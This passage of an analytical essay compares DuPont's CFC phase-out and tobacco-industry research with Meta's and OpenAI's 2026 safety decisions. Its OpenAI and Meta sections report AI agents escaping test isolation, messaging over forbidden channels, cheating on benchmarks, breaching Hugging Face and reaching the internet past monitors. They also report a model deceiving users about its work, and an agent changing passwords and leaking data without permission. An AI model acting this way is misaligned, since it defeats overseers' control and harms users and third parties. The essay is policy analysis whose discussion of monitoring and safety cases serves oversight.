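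DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its officials, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The new measurements probably explain why DuPont acted that month, but they can't explain its change of position in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. In a statement that year, DuPont said it saw no immediate danger and expected the main uncertainties to last for many years. After a decade of arguing that uncertainty was a reason to wait, it now treated uncertainty as a reason for a limit. Science did play some part in this. The statement noted that CFC production had started growing again, that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if fast growth continued, and that there were newer concerns about the contribution of CFCs to global warming.

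The change was easier because DuPont earned little from CFCs and expected substitutes to be more profitable. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of DuPont's sales. In the early 1980s the business's after-tax profit was only about 3% of sales, which would be $18 million a year on sales of $600 million. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. At five times the price, it could lose three-quarters of its volume and still take in 25% more revenue. The substitutes were more expensive to make, but DuPont expected higher profit margins because few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

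Some observers think DuPont also hoped to profit from the last years of CFCs, since a limit on supply raises prices. A DuPont manager, Michael Parr, later said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*). But Smith found that DuPont held its prices down after the treaty to keep customers for the substitutes, and Congress then taxed the windfall from the limit on supply. DuPont had also abandoned its research on the replacements in the early 1980s, which it would hardly have done if it had long planned to profit from a ban.

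The threat of American regulation explains the timing better. By 1986 Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were sure to come unless the industry acted first. DuPont had seen the effects of the United States regulating alone in 1978. A treaty would also bind its European rivals, and DuPont would support one only if American negotiators kept those rivals from gaining an advantage.

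Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation. Neither Smith nor Maxwell and Briscoe offer evidence that it influenced the decision, and a skin-cancer patient would have struggled to trace the disease to one company's chemicals. The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, which rules out another popular theory, that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were expiring.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed all of political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives. I think regulation was the most important reason for DuPont's change in 1986, because it would eventually force customers to pay for substitutes.

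DuPont also stopped supporting rules when they threatened its new products. Many of these were HCFCs, which still did some damage to ozone. When environmental groups tried to ban HCFCs too, DuPont warned Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them. It also continued making CFCs into the mid-1990s, saying that customers and governments needed them. Smith considers this a breach of the original promise. She thinks DuPont should have published objective standards of proof in advance and stood by them, which would at least have let outsiders tell when the company had broken its promise.

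### What the tobacco companies paid for

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. Experiments had just shown that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice, and studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to help pay for research into the question.

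The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Over four decades it gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of these scientists were respectable and did good work, but much of their research concerned the basic biology of cancer and other diseases. Relatively little could have shown how cigarettes caused disease or how to prevent it. The companies' lawyers also chose some of the projects, partly to find witnesses and evidence to use in court and before Congress.

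The research was useful to the tobacco companies even when it found nothing about smoking, because they could say that scientists were still investigating. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

Tobacco companies worked on less dangerous cigarettes in private. In the 1970s Liggett, one of the smaller companies, developed a cigarette that caused fewer tumours in mice, but never sold it. James Mold, who had helped run the research, later testified that the company's lawyers repeatedly tried to stop the project. Advertising a safer cigarette would have suggested that the existing ones were dangerous, and smokers could have used that in court. Liability discouraged a precaution in this case, and Strauss and colleagues' findings suggest it might also discourage an AI company from publishing what it knows about medical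 errors.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major tobacco companies had violated racketeering law. She found that they had deceived the public for about fifty years about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of low-tar cigarettes, and that they had used their joint research body to keep up a false controversy about the dangers. Her decision relied heavily on internal documents, most of which had become public only through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s.

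The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits. An appeals court had held that the racketeering law didn't allow this, so Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections instead. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers in 2017. A 1998 settlement with 46 states cost the companies far more, about $206 billion over 25 years, and also required them to close the Council for Tobacco Research.

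### Telling a solution from doubt

A company can pay for a solution by funding work that could make its product less harmful and then using the results. The same company can also pay for doubt, funding work because an unanswered question helps to postpone a rule. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s while it used scientific uncertainty to argue for delay. In 1979 it was still saying that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion, according to the campaign group Greenpeace in *Du Pont*.

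How a company will respond to unwelcome findings is more informative than the quality of the research it funds, since the tobacco companies paid for plenty of good science. DuPont had an employee on the panel that reported in 1988, and the company accepted the panel's findings within days. The cigarette companies' own scientists had accepted by the early 1960s that smoking probably caused cancer, but the companies kept denying it in public for more than thirty years.

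An AI company's alignment research resembles the search for CFC substitutes if a bad result can delay a release or change how the company trains its next model. It is more like the work of the Council for Tobacco Research if the company mainly cites it to persuade legislators that no rule is needed yet. An outsider would have to see the company's decisions as well as its papers to tell which it was.

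### Which conditions AI companies share

DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. Cigarette companies had no such replacement, so a rule that cut smoking would have shrunk their whole market even though it bound every competitor equally. AI developers are in between. Customers may pay extra for a more reliable model, but a rule that stops a company training a more capable one gives it no replacement to sell. Nor can anyone promise that a solution to alignment is about five years away, as Glas did for CFC substitutes.

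CFCs were also a small, mature business for DuPont, whereas the cigarette companies of 1954 sold little else. Google and Meta could lose a lot of AI revenue and still have their advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so in this respect they look more like the tobacco companies. AI sales are also growing very fast. Campaign Legal Center estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that people in the industry have already put more than $180 million into groups trying to influence the 2026 elections.

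Scientists could measure ozone, and in 1987 aircraft detected the chlorine compound that linked ozone loss to CFCs. Researchers have no equivalent measurement of alignment, particularly when a model can tell that it is being tested. But better measurement wouldn't guarantee that companies would be honest. The evidence against cigarettes was strong by the 1950s, and tobacco companies responded by attacking it.

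Like DuPont, an American AI developer has reason to dislike a rule that applies only in the United States, because foreign competitors could take its customers. The Montreal Protocol dealt with fewer than half a dozen major producers, whose output governments could count in tonnes. But an AI treaty would have to cover software that people can copy, and training runs whose danger depends on more than their size.

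The biggest difference between ozone loss and AI alignment failures is how much time there may be to correct a mistake. Ozone loss was gradual enough that DuPont could oppose further rules for twelve years and still help limit the damage afterwards. Some alignment failures would also be gradual, and companies could correct them in the same way. But if a failure led to permanent loss of control, a developer that waited for evidence as strong as DuPont had in 1988 would act too late.

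## Meta: doubts about the risk, opposition to rules and a delayed model

Meta took in more than $40 billion from advertising in every quarter of 2025, so Mark Zuckerberg would be freer than the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic to act if he came to believe AI was dangerous.

### Meta's view of the risk

In 2023, around the time LeCun was assuring people that engineers wouldn't deploy an unsafe system, he was arguing with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He told them their doomsday scenarios were "preposterous", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He thought regulating open research would leave AI to a few American and Chinese companies.

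Meta was then giving away its Llama models by publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want to make Llama a standard platform, like Google's Android, and earn money from services around it. But LeCun was prominent enough to choose where he worked and may have started the open-release policy himself, so he probably wasn't just repeating the company's position.

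In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He was more cautious a year later. In a July 2025 memo, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

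Meta also had a commercial reason to be careful. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Bosworth called Llama 4 a public disappointment. He said that Meta had used up its ideas for future models on Llama 3 and fallen behind, and that Zuckerberg then made AI the foundation of the whole company. A company gives up little by releasing a model for free while rivals are selling better ones, but it gives up more once its model might take the lead. Late in 2025 Meta turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026).

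Zuckerberg had changed his advisers too. In June 2025 he put Alexandr Wang in charge of AI and told staff that Wang was "the most impressive founder of his generation". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Wang is not a computer scientist. News of LeCun's departure came that November. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) attributed the departure to a disagreement about technology, in which LeCun wanted to try a different approach and Zuckerberg wanted to catch up with OpenAI. On that account, LeCun's views on safety were not a reason for his departure.

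On 10 August 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years and proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that no single system could serve everybody's conflicting values, so everyone should have their own superintelligent assistant, and people with competing interests will keep one another in check. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others were discussing. Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark.

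But giving everyone an agent balances power between people only if the agents do what their owners want. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds AI rather than whether anyone controls it. The manifesto proposes monitoring if the risk of losing control grows, but according to Platformer, Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic.

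Wang sounded more worried in November 2026. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limit, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

LeCun was confident in 2023 partly because he believed nobody yet knew how to build such a system. Zuckerberg and Wang think it is close, so they can't rely on that argument. Wang now doubts that people could keep control of it. Zuckerberg still agrees with LeCun that concentrated power is the greater danger.

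### What rules could cost Meta

A company that mainly sells access to its models loses its main product if a regulator blocks a release. Meta would be less exposed, because it might be able to keep its product going with another company's model. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that a good model isn't enough without a product, distribution and a good consumer experience, and that Meta was renting some models from its competitors. Meta's personal agent, Muse, ran on Anthropic's models early in its development.

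Rules about agents would be harder to avoid. A personal agent is useful because it can read its owner's messages, log in to accounts and buy things. Meta wants to offer free versions of its AI to billions of people. A law that required consent for every action, or made the company pay for every mistake, would affect Meta whichever model it used.

Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, Meta can't monitor how they use it, correct its faults or withdraw it. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models could therefore prohibit open release while still allowing closed models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

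In the manifesto, Zuckerberg also asks for faster approval of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which hold back Meta's Chinese competitors. Platformer notes that all of these policies would help Meta's business. For example, people whose work Meta used for training are suing it, and distillation would let it learn from the companies ahead of it. Zuckerberg could still sincerely believe in these policies.

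Meta's largest legal threat comes from its older products. Four US states want $1.4 trillion in penalties for harm to children on its social networks, which is nearly as much as the company is worth. In the tobacco case, a government asked for an enormous sum and received none of it, and the same could happen here. Still, even without an AI law, Zuckerberg can see how expensive a harmful product can become.

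### Which rules Meta has opposed

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would slow the development and use of the most capable models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta still had to obey the Act, but it gave up the agreed way to show its compliance. Zuckerberg published his memo about "novel safety concerns" twelve days later.

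Zuckerberg has also objected to fixed delays in the United States. In August 2026 the Trump administration was introducing a voluntary 30-day review of new models. He thought 30 days was a long time when the technology was changing so fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, a Greek account of his manifesto. He would rather companies share partly trained models with the government, so that officials could test them before training ended. This could reveal some problems earlier than a review just before release, but if officials found a problem late in training, they would have no guaranteed time to deal with it.

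Meta joined the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, while the government considered giving the accord legal force. Zuckerberg had endorsed independent evaluators earlier that month. Meta seems willing to accept outside checks that it arranges itself, but it has resisted a code tied to a law and a review with a timetable, and it has paid for campaigns against state regulation.

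### The delay of Muse

A Meta vice-president said in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* that the company could have released a version of Muse by April 2026. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta spent months working on the agent's safety features.

In August, Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was having success with a similar agent. Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, who runs AI products, and said Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three anonymous people who knew about the meeting. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Zuckerberg had acted because of Instinct and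 said the company had waited several months to get the product right.

A week after the release, Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against a coordinated slowdown, which Amodei had just proposed. He wrote that Meta had waited, without asking its competitors to do the same, because waiting was right "for people and for us" (The Business Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg weighs in on AI safety; favours evaluators over slowdown*). He said that companies already faced liability for harm, and that people wouldn't use agents that ignored their instructions. "Any lab that doesn’t focus on alignment will fall behind," he added (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*).

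Meta may have delayed Muse for safety and then released it because of a competitor. Zuckerberg's argument about the market would explain both decisions. Meta had reason to wait because customers might distrust a faulty agent, but waiting made less sense once they could get an agent from Instinct.

Users don't seem to have punished Meta for the faults that remained. Muse gave one user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission, and in another case it read someone's private text messages. Users could notice faults like these, yet The Indian Express reported more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users.

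### A board that Zuckerberg can replace

Zuckerberg promised in the manifesto that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to develop superintelligence. Axios calls the board Meta's "independent board", but Reporter.gr identifies it as the company's ordinary board of directors. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content on its social networks, is a separate body.

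Axios says that once the directors have approved the criteria, they can review whether a release meets them, whereas Reporter.gr says they can decide whether it does. If the directors can only review a release, they might be unable to stop it.

Shareholders elect Meta's directors. Companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, held about 56.1% of the voting power in October 2026, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) puts his share at 60.6%. The directors could overrule him as chief executive, but either share would give him enough votes to replace them.

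Meta's directors do have some influence over Zuckerberg. In late 2025, management and the board concluded that the company would need much more money for AI, and they considered raising it by selling non-voting shares. Zuckerberg wanted to be able to sell some of his own stock without losing control, which the directors thought unfair to other shareholders. After months of argument, the three directors negotiating with him discussed resigning, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*. He eventually accepted limits on how much stock he could sell while keeping his votes.

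Directors could also threaten to resign over an unsafe model, which would embarrass Zuckerberg and might frighten the investors whose money he now needs. But in the dispute over shares they were protecting Meta's shareholders, which is a normal part of a director's job, and they might not risk as much to protect people who own no shares.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of that board, says that a body overseeing an AI company should make binding decisions, have secure funding and control its own membership. The body should also publish its decisions and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience. Meta's board of directors doesn't meet the condition on membership, because Zuckerberg can choose the directors.

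The board had an early opportunity to use its new power with Muse. The directors had seen a demonstration in February, but The Indian Express's account of the August meeting mentions only Zuckerberg, Wang and Friedman. The board may have reviewed the release separately, or the promise may apply to models and not to products built on them.

### Why Meta acted

Ordinary product caution best explains why Meta delayed Muse. Any software company would worry about an agent that sends its owner to fraudulent shops, and Zuckerberg described the delay as part of Meta's day-to-day work. Ordering it didn't require him to believe that humans could lose control of AI.

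Fear of regulation is a better explanation for the promise about the board. Zuckerberg made it in the same manifesto in which he opposed policies that would slow releases, while politicians were debating how much control of AI to take. The promise could help him argue that the industry was already supervising itself, and it constrained him little because he could replace the directors. Public relations probably played some part too, since one of Meta's models had just hacked another company.

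There is less evidence that Zuckerberg has changed his mind about the danger. His main worry in 2026 was the concentration of power, as it had been in 2024. But he now hears different advice, including Wang's warning. In July 2026 Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to prepare a way of slowing development. Zuckerberg could dismiss such fears as the opinions of outsiders when LeCun was his chief scientist, but he can't easily do that now that they come from people he put in charge.

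Meta could provide better evidence of a changed belief by making a sacrifice that its customers would never ask for. It might withhold the weights of a popular model because tests showed that criminals could misuse it, or support a law requiring independent tests before any open release. Its promise to spend most of its computing power on serving people, instead of on AI systems that improve themselves, is weaker evidence because serving people is how Meta makes money. An auditor would have to find out whether Meta had given up any research it otherwise wanted to do.

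The test records for Muse would show whether Meta had fixed the password problem before the release or accepted the risk. The board's minutes would show whether the directors had ever refused a model that Zuckerberg wanted to launch. A refusal after Congress had lost interest in regulating AI would be especially informative, since DuPont stopped paying for CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation receded.

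## OpenAI: calls for regulation, training pauses and a cancelled release

Meta delayed Muse for several months and then released it. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also paused training twice in three months. Over the same period, it was asking Congress to regulate the industry. Sixteen months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators that one form of regulation would be disastrous.

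### Altman's changing position on regulation

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, because "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". ChatGPT was less than six months old and well ahead of its competitors. Licensing would have constrained OpenAI, but it would also have hindered any company trying to catch up.

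Altman was less supportive of rules that would soon apply to OpenAI. About a week later he said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, but he took this back within days. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions from the developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules were a matter for Congress.

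On 8 May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. He now stressed competition with China, where the start-up DeepSeek had recently built a cheap rival to OpenAI's best models. He wanted a light federal framework instead of different rules in every state. OpenAI also had much more to lose from a delay than in 2023. In January it and its partners had announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and in March investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

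OpenAI loosened its safety framework that spring. The revised version let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, complained that a new company statement on safety leaned towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025).

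On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation that would make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It admitted that it didn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Three days earlier, it had reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month it also asked for international standards, partly to prevent a patchwork of national rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

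A duty to publish progress wouldn't give anyone the power to refuse a model, which the licensing agency Altman proposed could have done. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of Senate Commerce Committee talks that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules.

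By then OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, in what could be two of the largest offerings ever. Federal requirements could reduce their profits by slowing releases or forcing product changes, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A national law might still suit OpenAI if it replaced stricter state laws and bound its competitors too. The timing of Altman's changes fits the company's commercial interests fairly well, but OpenAI also had a new reason to want rules in September 2026. Two months earlier, its agents had attacked another company.

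### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the job to a new "superalignment" team and set a deadline of four years. The amount promised was fixed, so it would fall to 2% of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, Leike partly because of his concerns about AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned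 down its requests for chips. There is no public data on whether OpenAI's other teams used the rest of the promised computing power for alignment.

OpenAI published an unrelated 20% figure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), where it estimated that automated monitoring of its models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The figure is not a share of the company's total computing power, and it covers catching bad behaviour, not research into preventing it.

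Monitoring is still the best public evidence of what OpenAI spends on safety, because the cost recurs and grows as the company uses its models more. Since the summer, OpenAI has required monitoring for all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The requirement covers every use of tools by Astra, Sol's more capable successor.

OpenAI said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it gave no total. Outsiders don't know what share of its computing power goes to that research, how many employees it moved to safety work after July or how much the pauses cost it in sales. They would also need to agree on what counts as a safety measure. OpenAI presents the rebuilding of its research network as one, but any company would repair its network after an intruder got in.

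### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but the agents got out, exchanged messages through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

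OpenAI had missed early signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI protected its commercial products better than it protected these tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

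These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight. It also had a legitimate reason to relax some safeguards, since it wanted to measure everything the models could do. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because monitoring a model need not make it less capable. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. If pressure to be careful came mainly from customers, we would expect the weakest safeguards in places like this, where no customer was using the model.

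### What OpenAI stopped

| Decision in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the Hugging Face attack | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some other research and training; customer products |
| Delay of its largest planned RL run | That run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Pause after an agent reached the internet in September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
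| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its planned release | Indefinitely | Plans to build later models on the same base model |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. It was the first time the company had paused any AI development for safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI told readers of its policy newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

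OpenAI later published figures showing how little a restriction on one model can reduce overall computing use. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework, so it allowed staff to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, in the RL work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

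Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total computing power. For every 100 units OpenAI had been using, Astra's use fell from 25 to 10 and the other models' use rose from 75 to 88, so OpenAI was still using about 98. The new rule made the most dangerous model harder to train but barely reduced total training. Much of the Astra work before 7 August was also for testing safety improvements, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much commercial work moved.

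The September pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run was meant to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff who received its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

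OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for more gaps. It also permanently stopped training the model involved, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, says that OpenAI decided to pause within those hours. But OpenAI counted 11 days between the start of the pause and 1 October, so it started around 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work then and widened the pause later. If so, the bad publicity over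 the government websites can't have been the original reason for the pause.

Three days after that announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The September pause did not cover this model, so the cancellation was a separate decision.

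In its announcements, OpenAI attributed both pauses to the company as a whole. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and Jain explained the decision, but we can't tell from this whether she could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted it to go ahead.

### How training resumed

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. By then it had cut its training systems off from the live internet. It had also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The models found previously unknown ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from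 its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

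### Safety or self-protection?

OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Altman told CNBC that the decision was a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation still put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi thought gave Anthropic a clear lead. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI was giving up an upgrade rather than its main product.

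The training pauses are better evidence that OpenAI would put safety before its schedule. Most customers would not have noticed if training had continued, and OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also abandoned a model after an incident that it said it had contained.

But OpenAI had reason to fear more than lost customers, because lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and any new incident could bring lawsuits or frighten investors before the share offering. On the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. He cited OpenAI's own warnings about the danger of AI to support his motion. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

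Fear of federal regulation explains less of what OpenAI did. During the September pause, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", but OpenAI kept its models paused for several more days and still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. DuPont, by contrast, stopped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of federal regulation receded. A few days is a short time to judge by, though, and OpenAI still faced the threat of action by the states and the courts.

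I think self-protection could explain all of these decisions, though OpenAI's leaders may have been frightened as well. Every pause followed an incident. The evidence that safety had overridden profit would be much stronger if OpenAI had paused for a long time before anything went wrong, or cancelled a model that customers would have loved.

When OpenAI announced the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Altman and Brockman later joined the company in proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with a safety check at each new limit. They said the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post. The proposal did not specify where the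 limits should be or what a company must do to pass the first check.

### A safety case before training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring companies to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Companies have traditionally written safety cases in industries where accidents can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

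A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that people can check. A developer might claim that a training run can't harm anyone outside the company because the model can't reach the internet, and because monitors would catch it if it did. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September rested on these two assumptions. The model reached the internet, so the first was false. The monitors raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed.

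Beyond containment, OpenAI's guidelines would have developers remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only RL training, not how a company uses a model afterwards, but they would require a company to make a case for safety before it could continue training. In 2025, Brundage had accused OpenAI of wanting to release models until somebody proved that they were dangerous.

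*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, makes two main objections to relying on safety cases. It considers a version in which outside auditors can stop a company's development if they find its case for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover thinks this would act too late, because a company should slow down before it reaches the point of danger. He also thinks it would miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids the timing problem because it applies during training, but it does less about theft.

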